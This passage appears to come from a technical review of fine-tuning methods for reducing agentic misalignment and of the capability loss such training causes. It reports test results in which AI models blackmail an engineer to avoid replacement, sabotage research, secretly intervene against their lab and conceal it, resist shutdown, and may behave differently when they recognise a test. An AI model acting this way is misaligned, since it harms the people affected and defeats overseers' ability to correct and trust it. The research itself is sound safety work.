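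Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. In *Conditional misalignment*, prompts resembling the bad training data still brought out misbehaviour after SFT on good answers, and also after two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and inoculation prompting. In all three cases, the triggered models were as broadly misaligned as those without any remedy. The researchers chose the bad data but did not design the trigger, which came from the context in which the model had learned to misbehave. A developer who still has the suspect training data can therefore use its formats and subjects in both test prompts and the SFT repair.

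## Misconduct in agent tasks: training on examples or on reasons

Even without a planted trigger, a model can misbehave in situations that its safety training never covered. In 2025, researchers found that models that behaved well in conversation sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. At Anthropic, SFT on examples of good conduct in similar situations helped only a little, while SFT on answers that also explained the reasons for that conduct removed most of the misconduct. The reasons may not account for all of the improvement, because the answers that included them also differed in other ways, and in a small controlled experiment even an irrelevant sentence produced much of the same effect.

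### The blackmail test

In the best-known test, Claude Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It reads emails implying that another AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. According to passages from Anthropic's safety report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of how it tried to fix the problem, reports rates of up to 96% for Opus 4 across versions of the test.

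*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. It uses three tests of this kind, called honeypots because each offers the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. One lets the model blackmail someone, another lets it sabotage research, and the third lets it frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged across the three tests.

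Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a gap in the safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI character in science fiction might. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

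### Good answers and answers with reasons

The researchers first tried SFT on situations that closely resembled the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots, sampled the model's answers and used another model to remove those that showed misconduct. This left about 10,000 transcripts, totalling 30 million tokens. Training on them reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well.

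The SFT loss suggests one reason for this weak result. Suppose that the model takes the bait on a prompt $x$ with probability $q$. Filtering removes the bad answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the good ones unchanged, so the training data has the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{good}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-q}$$

for every good answer $y$. The KL divergence between this distribution and the model's own is $-\ln(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.22, that comes to 0.25 nats for the whole answer, or 0.00025 nats per token for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The data therefore contains little that is new to the model, and much of each update probably goes into fitting the wording of particular samples.

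Next, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while sampling the answers, then deleted them before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

All the answers, with and without the added instructions, avoided the misconduct that the tasks invited, but in different ways. In one answer without the instructions, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats discusses its rival's safety record at length and then rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. In an answer with them, the assistant works out why changing performance data would falsify records and decides to object openly to the unfair comparison. Both explanations appeared in the visible answers because the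 researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning stage.

Anthropic's shorter account describes this step as rewriting the answers to include deliberation about values and ethics, but the longer account says the answers were new samples. The comparison therefore isn't between the same answers with and without reasons. The added instructions could also have changed the model's plans, its tone and its openness with colleagues. They also made the answers less like the model's usual ones, which gives SFT more to change. The drop to 3% shows that better answers matter a great deal, but not how much of the benefit comes from the reasons.

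One variant supports the idea that the size of the change matters. The researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved answers and kept it there during training, which reduced misconduct more. The instruction raises $q$, so a good answer is more surprising and produces a larger correction. With $q$ at 0.8, for instance, the divergence would be 1.6 nats instead of 0.25.

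Removing bad actions from training data can also leave other harmful influences in place. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic records of tool use, some of which came from adversarial scenarios. The tuned models leaked confidential information more often in staged dilemmas, and filtering harmful actions out of the dataset made no meaningful difference. The blackmail rate stayed below 3% in all the tuned models.

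### Giving advice instead of facing the dilemma

Training a model on imitations of a test makes the test less informative, because the model can do well by learning to recognise a honeypot without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots.

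The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on defences that act without human approval. Claude declines to name a number, explains why the decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

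To produce this "difficult advice" data, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 at every stage:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Write scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the prompts.
4. Review and improve them.
5. Answer each prompt under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
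6. Reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The table compares the resulting versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Filtered answers to honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Answers to honeypots sampled with the best instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
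| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data reduced misconduct as much as the largest honeypot dataset did, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The researchers' summary gives its misconduct rate as zero, while their later comparisons imply 1%. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations. This makes it the stronger fix, because the advice data could not have taught the model what a honeypot looks like.

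A plausible explanation is that conversations about power grids and copyright disputes have little in common with a blackmail test except the values behind the answers. The easiest way for the model to fit the advice data may therefore be to strengthen those values, which also apply when it has to act for itself.

However, using training data unlike the test was not enough on its own. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, worse than with filtered honeypot answers. The model that wrote the unrewritten answers had already been told to follow the constitution. Similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% with the honeypots, so the quality of the answers seems to matter more when the training data is less like the test. Leaving out the review of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error.

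SFT on the first dataset barely reduced agentic misconduct, but SFT on better answers from the same model nearly eliminated it. Kutasov and colleagues went through many versions of their data to get this result. A researcher who had compared a new method only with SFT on the first dataset would have wrongly concluded that SFT barely works on agentic misconduct.

### Constitution documents and stories

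The researchers next tried to change the expectations about AI that the model had formed in pretraining. They trained a base model on synthetic documents, including stories about AI characters who behave well and discussions of the constitution in forms such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. They then applied SFT on a small, generic set of conversations so that the model could act as an assistant. The documents describe good conduct without demonstrating it in the assistant's answers.

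Training on a large collection of documents that emphasised positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many showed an AI character handling ordinary difficult conversations calmly. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

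The 19% from documents and the 1% from difficult advice are not directly comparable. The document experiments started from a base model and measured only blackmail, whereas the advice experiments started from a finished Claude model and averaged three tests. The documents did use far more data, with over 300 million tokens in one collection, and blackmail was still falling as that collection grew.

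Documents taught the constitution's contents better than chat data did. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, the models recalled it less accurately and made up more details. They suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns from conversations how to use them. The two formats performed more similarly on open-ended questions about values. The trained models also did not fully apply what they had learned to themselves, since they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

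To test whether the gains would last, the researchers gave four versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning. One version had received only generic SFT. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those had then received high-quality SFT on harmlessness or on the model's values. The versions that started out better stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging for a developer who applies SFT before reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen training environments that reward harmless behaviour. Reinforcement learning that accidentally rewards cheating would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat under those conditions.

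Varied training also helped in reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary harmful requests made scores on the honeypots improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

### Model Spec Midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a similar use of documents on open models. A model spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that describes how a model should behave. The researchers first trained the models on many synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons for it, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. They then used ordinary SFT on conversations that follow the spec, a step they call alignment fine-tuning.

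A small experiment shows why the documents might help. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The cheese examples fit both values equally well, so this difference came from the documents rather than the SFT data.

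For the main test, the researchers wrote a spec that discusses self-preservation and encourages calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, but in the test the model managed company email and could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The stronger SFT baseline was trained on written reasoning as well as answers. The figures are average misalignment rates in percent.

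| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Midtraining also made fine-tuning without written reasoning more effective than the baseline with reasoning. But midtraining added 41 million tokens of documents, so the methods did not receive equal amounts of training. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, the baseline with reasoning caught up in Qwen3-32B, and both approaches reduced misconduct to nearly zero. Midtraining therefore greatly reduces the amount of fine-tuning data needed, but its advantage may disappear if a developer has enough good examples.

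de la Fuente and Conmy provide an independent check on two of the released Qwen3-32B models. The average rate was 12.3% after fine-tuning alone and 4.3% with midtraining, although both models had also lost some general ability. All of the improvement came from data leaks, which fell from 20.0% to zero, while the rate in the scenario that endangers an employee rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

They also trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers written by Claude Opus, without any midtraining, and reached rates of 1.8% to 2.7%. SFT can therefore do better on this test than the released baseline did. These figures come from different test sessions, and in one case an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when de la Fuente and Conmy tested them together. Even so, the Qwen3-32B results make it hard to conclude that midtraining beats well-executed SFT.

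Li and colleagues also compared specs that contained the same five rules. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. This is better evidence that giving reasons helps than the Claude comparison, because the researchers matched the longer specs in length and used the same number of training tokens for every spec.

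### A controlled case with boxed answers

de la Fuente and Conmy studied the effect of reasons with a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary mathematics problems with boxed answers, and then asked it questions on other subjects, such as gifts and technical help. With examples alone, it boxed only 10.3% of these answers, having apparently learned that boxes belong to mathematics.

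They then added one sentence to the start of every training answer and left the rest unchanged.

| Opening sentence in the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}." | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
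| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The first sentence states a rule rather than a reason for it, so it is a very simple stand-in for the ethical explanations in Claude's training. It still made the behaviour almost universal. But the sentence about a larger set of problems, which does not mention boxes, produced a gain 62% as large. If that version had been the only one with an added sentence, its success would have looked like evidence for teaching reasons.

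de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the 62.5%. They suspect that the sentence makes a question look like a mathematics problem, so they don't treat it as neutral in effect. Another possibility follows from the way a model continues its own text. If $s$ is the opening sentence, then

$$P(\text{box}) = P(s)\,P(\text{box}\mid s) + \bigl(1-P(s)\bigr)\,P(\text{box}\mid \text{no } s).$$

Training makes the model likely to begin with $s$ whatever the question. Because $s$ always comes before a boxed answer in the training data, the model may learn to produce a box after it, even if the meaning of $s$ is irrelevant. The model would then box its answers on new subjects without having learned any principle.

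The meaning of the sentence must still matter, since no neutral sentence came close to 94.5%. The run with no loss on the boxed answer also supports this, because the model was never trained directly to write the box but did so in nearly every answer, presumably following the rule it had just stated. The effect also persisted when the rule's position within the answer varied. Stating a rule therefore seems to help in its own right, but part of any gain from added text may come from the format. The Claude experiments had no control with equally long but irrelevant deliberation.

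Two further experiments used fuller explanations. In one, on animal welfare, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same advice, justified either by animals' capacity to suffer or by practical reasons such as cost and cleanliness. The model trained on reasons about suffering showed more concern for animals on new questions. However, the judge scored expressed concern, which had been removed from the practical training answers. In the other experiment, training on explanations of why a model should keep running made the model argue more strongly against being shut down, so training on reasons can spread unwanted behaviour as well as good behaviour.

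### How later training erases good conduct

de la Fuente and Conmy measured how far harmless SFT erases good conduct by training the two released Qwen3-32B models further on general examples that the original Qwen model had answered itself. Misconduct rose again in both. At the worst point, the model with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the one with midtraining. To take invented rates, if training had lowered misconduct from 45% to 10%, these losses would bring it back to about 41% and 24%.

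Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The loss of good conduct is still surprising because the later examples contained no misconduct and had nothing to do with self-preservation. But nothing in the later training favoured keeping the good conduct, as was also the case with the planted behaviours. Midtraining may have helped because the model had learned the same values from a second kind of text.

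The order of training also mattered. When ordinary examples followed the alignment training, one model misbehaved in 41.0% of the tests, about as often as the original, compared with 4.0% when the researchers mixed such examples in from the start. Later training erased more of the good conduct when it continued to train the same LoRA correction than when that correction was merged into the weights and a new one was trained.

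The improvements in Claude lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training itself rewarded harmless conduct, so the Claude and Qwen results do not contradict each other. The Qwen result is the more relevant warning for a developer who plans to add more skills after safety training.

### Whether models recognise the test

All of these rates come from invented situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. This risk is greatest after training on imitations of the test, since the examples could teach a model what a test looks like. Kutasov and colleagues used models that finished pretraining before the original blackmail research became public, so the models couldn't have read about the scenario, but they might still have noticed that it was artificial.

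Models can often distinguish test prompts from prompts in normal use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes on six open models separated the two kinds of prompt with scores above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

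But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap (a difference in behaviour linked to being observed) of more than 1%. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their actions. Recognition could even make the results look worse. If Claude misbehaved because it took the prompt for fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues suggest, the original rates may have overstated the risk in real work.

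*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests models in new scenarios. In one, agents at a fictional AI laboratory learn that the team will go ahead with an experiment they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. None of the Claude models intervened secretly, but Opus 4.5 openly blocked or changed the work in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. Both came after the improvements to Claude's training, so training that led to near-perfect scores on the blackmail test did not prevent all unauthorised action. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would expose failures, partly by testing Opus 4.5, so these rates probably exaggerate how often such failures occur.

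Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that it might be in a test, in 12 of the 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that the suspicion affected its behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. A more direct method is to suppress the recognition. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Applying the same check to the models trained on difficult advice would show whether their good conduct depends on recognising the test, but it requires access to the models' internals.

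## Loss of general capability and how to limit it

Qwen3-32B's misconduct almost disappeared when de la Fuente and Conmy trained it on answers by Claude Opus, but its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from about 70% to 48%. SFT changes weights that many abilities share, so training away a fault can damage unrelated skills. The size of the loss depends largely on who wrote the training answers and what else is in the training data. Many studies could miss this loss because they test general ability with a few hundred questions or with tasks that a damaged model can still do.

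### Answers written by another model

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether it matters which model writes the training answers. They used SFT to give Qwen3.5-4B two traits, concern for animal welfare and a wish to keep running. GPT-4.1 drafted the answers, and either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each set. They call answers on-model if the model being trained wrote them, and off-model if another model did.

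The main test of general ability was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For both traits, training on off-model rewrites lowered the score more than training on on-model ones, but produced a stronger trait. A follow-up added rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 and by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the trained model. The original Qwen3.5-4B scored 72.7% to 74.2% in these tests. After welfare training, it scored 67.2% with its own rewrites and 67.5% with those of its larger relative. After self-preservation training, it scored 68.9% and 69.4%, respectively. With rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5, the scores ranged from 57.1% to 60.4%.

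The damage was greater when the answers were more improbable to the model being trained. The ability of the model that wrote the answers doesn't explain the pattern, since answers from a much larger Qwen model did no more harm than those from the small one. The link with improbability fits the SFT gradient, which is largest for improbable tokens. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many of these tokens, and most have more to do with phrasing than with animal welfare. The evidence is only correlational, because the models that wrote the answers also differ in other ways.

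The smaller loss of capability may also be partly due to the model learning less of the trait. On a welfare scale from 0 to 5, the model scored 2.03 after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites and 1.65 after training on Qwen3.6-27B's. A stricter comparison would stop each run at the same trait strength and then measure GPQA.

The damage did not appear on every test. In the welfare experiment, there was no clear difference between on-model and off-model rewrites on 400 MMLU questions. On 400 problems from MATH, a mathematics test, both kinds of training lowered scores by a similar amount. The evidence against off-model answers in these experiments therefore comes mainly from GPQA.

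### Mixing in replay

A model that misbehaves may not write good enough examples of the conduct a developer wants, so on-model answers are not always an option. Developers can instead use stronger off-model answers with replay, which mixes in ordinary examples unrelated to the behaviour being corrected to preserve the model's existing capabilities.

de la Fuente and Conmy tested this on the fine-tuning stage of Model Spec Midtraining, which aims to make good conduct extend to new situations. They used 9,963 answers by Claude Opus to teach the conduct. For replay, they had the original Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 general instructions, so that replay made up about 23% of the examples. The misconduct rate below averages the two scenarios in which the model could leak data or endanger an employee. All figures are percentages.

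| Training data | GPQA | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70 | about 40–46 |
| Opus answers | 48.0 | 1.8–2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B's own answers about the desired conduct | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Opus answers, with replay mixed in from the start | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Opus answers first, replay afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Opus answers, ignoring the most surprising 5% of tokens | 63.3 | 4.3 |

Mixed replay recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and kept misconduct low across three training runs. It did better on both measures than having Qwen write the examples of good conduct itself. Adding replay after the conduct training restored GPQA accuracy just as well but undid the improvement in conduct. That run came from an earlier experiment, and the paper gives two figures for one of its scenarios, 35.3% and 48%, so it is uncertain how much misconduct returned. Both figures are far above the 5.4% for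 mixed replay in the same scenario.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet answer the same 2,956 instructions. With Sonnet's answers as replay, the model scored 38.9% on GPQA, compared with 71.7% with Qwen's answers in a matched test. Misconduct was about 1% with either set. The Sonnet result comes from a single run, but it matched the researchers' prediction. It suggests that replaying general instructions is not enough to protect a model's skills if another model wrote the answers.

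The SFT gradient suggests why these versions of replay differ. Suppose the original model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities $p_0$, and the model in training now gives them $p$. If the replay answers are ordinary samples from the original model, their average gradient on the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}[\,p - e_y\,] = p - p_0 .$$

At the start of training, $p$ equals $p_0$ and the average gradient is zero. Once training on the Opus answers has changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, the gradient pulls that behaviour back towards the original model's. If the original model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and training has lowered it to 0.3, replay raises the token's logit by 0.3 on average for a step of size 1. Replay therefore works much like a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on ordinary prompts.

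Including replay from the start limits the side effects while the model continues to learn good conduct from the Opus answers. Replay added afterwards can also bring back the misconduct, because it moves the model towards its original behaviour. If Sonnet writes the replay, $p_0$ in the formula becomes Sonnet's distribution, so the training moves Qwen away from its original behaviour on ordinary prompts too.

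Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to ignore the 5% of tokens in the Opus answers that the original Qwen model found least probable. This removes many of the largest gradients, and it recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. It worked less well with full fine-tuning, where GPQA accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 56.6%. Combining it with replay gave 65.7% on GPQA and 14.0% misconduct, both worse than with replay alone. Some of the ignored tokens had probably helped teach the model the intended behaviour.

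### Lost skill and unfinished answers

A test score can fall because the model knows less or because it no longer completes the task. In the Qwen3-32B experiments, both happened. After full fine-tuning on the Opus answers alone, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with about 98% for the original model. With replay, it gave a final answer to about 96%.

Scoring only the completed answers would hide the tuned model's loss of accuracy. It was right on 50.5% of all questions, or about 71% of those it finished, which matches the original model. But the questions it left unfinished were harder than average, so the 71% comes from an easier set. When de la Fuente and Conmy compared the models on the same completed questions, the tuned ones were less accurate. A higher token limit would not have helped, because their accuracy stopped rising well before the limit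 of 20,000 tokens.

Test settings can hide or exaggerate such losses. A scoring program that accepts any letter near the end of a response may credit an answer the model never reached, while a low limit on response length can cut off an undamaged model that reasons at length. Training settings matter too, because Qwen3 models can either write out their reasoning before answering or skip it. De la Fuente and Conmy warn that using a single setting for a mix of examples with and without reasoning can train the model to leave its reasoning empty, which lowers GPQA scores and weakens the desired behaviour. Researchers who made this formatting error in a baseline would wrongly attribute the losses to SFT.

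### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a general rule for how much a model forgets. They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task, whatever the training method. They measure this movement as

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the tuned one. A developer can calculate it without knowing which older skills are at risk.

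In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in others. GRPO had no explicit KL penalty. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities. They measured the language models' older abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and HumanEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the older scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in the older scores.

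To study the cause on a much smaller problem, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered the second question by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because many outputs were equally correct, two training runs could both reach perfect accuracy but end up at very different distances from the original network.

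In the small network, a curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The $R^2$ was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of the size of the weight changes, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the activations. For the language models, the KL divergence gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but it could also mean that forgetting has other causes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 0.96 as a result across several kinds of training, without mentioning that it comes from the small network.

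The best evidence that KL matters more than the training method comes from changing the SFT data. On the digit task, SFT on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the original network's outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. Using the SFT loss function therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large loss of skill, at least on this task.

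### Why training on a model's own samples moves it less

Suppose the original network sees a handwritten 4. It gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.2, and spreads the other 0.2 over odd digits. (These numbers are invented.) A method that samples the network's own answers and keeps the correct ones will see "4" three times as often as "8". Training towards that mixture leads to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

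$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.6} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.2} = \ln 1.25 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

An SFT dataset that labels every even digit "8" would also produce perfect accuracy, but it would move the network by $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only correct samples gives the correct distribution closest to the starting one in this sense. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest perfect solution, under conditions that large neural networks do not generally meet. Both proofs concern the divergence of the new model from the old, but the divergence of the old from the new predicted forgetting best. In the small network, the two predicted it almost equally well, at 0.93 and 0.96 respectively.

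Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by pushing down bad answers. Lai and colleagues, in work from the same year, thought this was why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Source of the answers | Pushes down bad answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's current samples | Yes | Low |
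| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's current samples | No | Low |
| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes | High |
| SFT | Fixed data | No | High |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on fresh samples that pass a correctness check. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so where the answers come from seems to matter more than the use of negative examples. The comparison covers only one task and one model.

Training a model on its own samples may change it too little to remove an unwanted behaviour, as with the filtered answers to Claude's honeypots. A model that almost never behaves well in some situation also produces few good samples to learn from, which is probably why GRPO collapsed on the Qwen3-4B model that cheated.

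*RL's Razor* also challenges the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern only when they stored the weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps two to three significant digits, so very small changes to a weight are lost in rounding. With a more precise format, all the weights changed and the model performed identically. The number of unchanged weights may therefore depend more on the number format than on how many weights training would change without rounding.

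### How far the rule holds, and what learning rate and LoRA add

The results on authorship fit the rule, since improbable answers should move a model further. The replay results are harder to reconcile with it. Qwen3-32B trained on the same Opus answers with and without replay, and its misconduct was low in both cases, but its GPQA scores differed by about 20 points. If forgetting depends only on how far the model moves on the new task, replay must have reduced that movement, which de la Fuente and Conmy did not measure. A simpler possibility is that replay directly protected behaviour on ordinary prompts. In that case, KL on the new task predicts forgetting well only when a model trains on nothing else.

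The learning rate can also undermine claims that SFT forgets more, because too high a rate exaggerates the damage, as it may have done in the comparison with pinpoint tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings, so the gap they found is unlikely to come from one badly chosen rate, although their results cover only the settings they tried.

LoRA often limits forgetting as well. It preserved Llama-2-13B's mathematical ability in the pinpoint-tuning controls, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues, also found less forgetting. But it found less learning too, so LoRA may preserve a model's skills simply by teaching it less.

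LoRA did not prevent the damage from the Opus answers. In Qwen3-32B, GPQA fell to 48.0% with LoRA and 50.5% with full fine-tuning. With replay, the scores were 68.7% and 65.2%, so replay made a difference of 15 to 21 points, far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The differences between those two methods are not meaningful, because a score near 50% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. The methods also used different learning rates, 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning ran only once.

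Forgetting in the small network was weakly related to how much the weights changed, which may explain these mixed results. A low learning rate or a low-rank correction limits changes to the weights, but even a small change can alter many outputs. To judge an SFT baseline, readers need to see the full trade-off between the repair and general ability at several learning rates, ideally with replay in some of the runs.

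### A capability check that allows large losses

Many safety papers test general ability only to rule out severe damage. One example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a large study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents read the literature, then proposed and tested about 1,600 training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not use answers from a stronger model.

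Every trained model had to pass a capability check of 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule misses large losses. Suppose the original model follows 70% of the IFEval prompts. With 200 prompts, the interval extends about 6 points below that score. The tuned model's interval extends about 7 points above its score, so the intervals stop overlapping only after a fall of about 13 points. A standard test of the difference would detect a fall of about 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

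Models trained with the winning methods lost some ability. IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five. Each drop was small enough to pass, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall in every run, even though some runs shared a starting model. MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight runs. GSM8K scores did so in seven, but fell by 10.0 points in the reward-hacking run. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than these scores support. It also acknowledges that the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

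The full report marks the rejected methods on graphs of the ten main runs but gives counts only for additional experiments. In one on jailbreaks, 48 of 453 trained models failed either the capability check or a test for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). When the agents worked on ten safety problems at once in GLM-4-32B, a wider set of checks rejected 73 of 340 models, 69 of them at least partly for over-refusal. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the checks rejected 90 of 227 models, 24 of which had failed on GSM8K. Recorded capability failures were therefore fairly uncommon, which is expected because the capability check misses a ten-point drop.

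The choice of tests matters as much as their size. In this study, the MMLU score depended only on which of four letters had the highest logit, so the model never had to write an answer. A model that fails to finish its answers, like the tuned Qwen3-32B, could easily pass such a test. None of the three tests covers programming, long documents, languages other than English, or tool use.

IFEval was a useful choice because repairs of this kind can make a model worse at following instructions. A model that learns to ignore misleading text in a prompt may also start to ignore legitimate instructions. The agents expected this problem, so their best method for reducing deception included many examples in which the model obeys harmless formatting instructions. The model's IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points.

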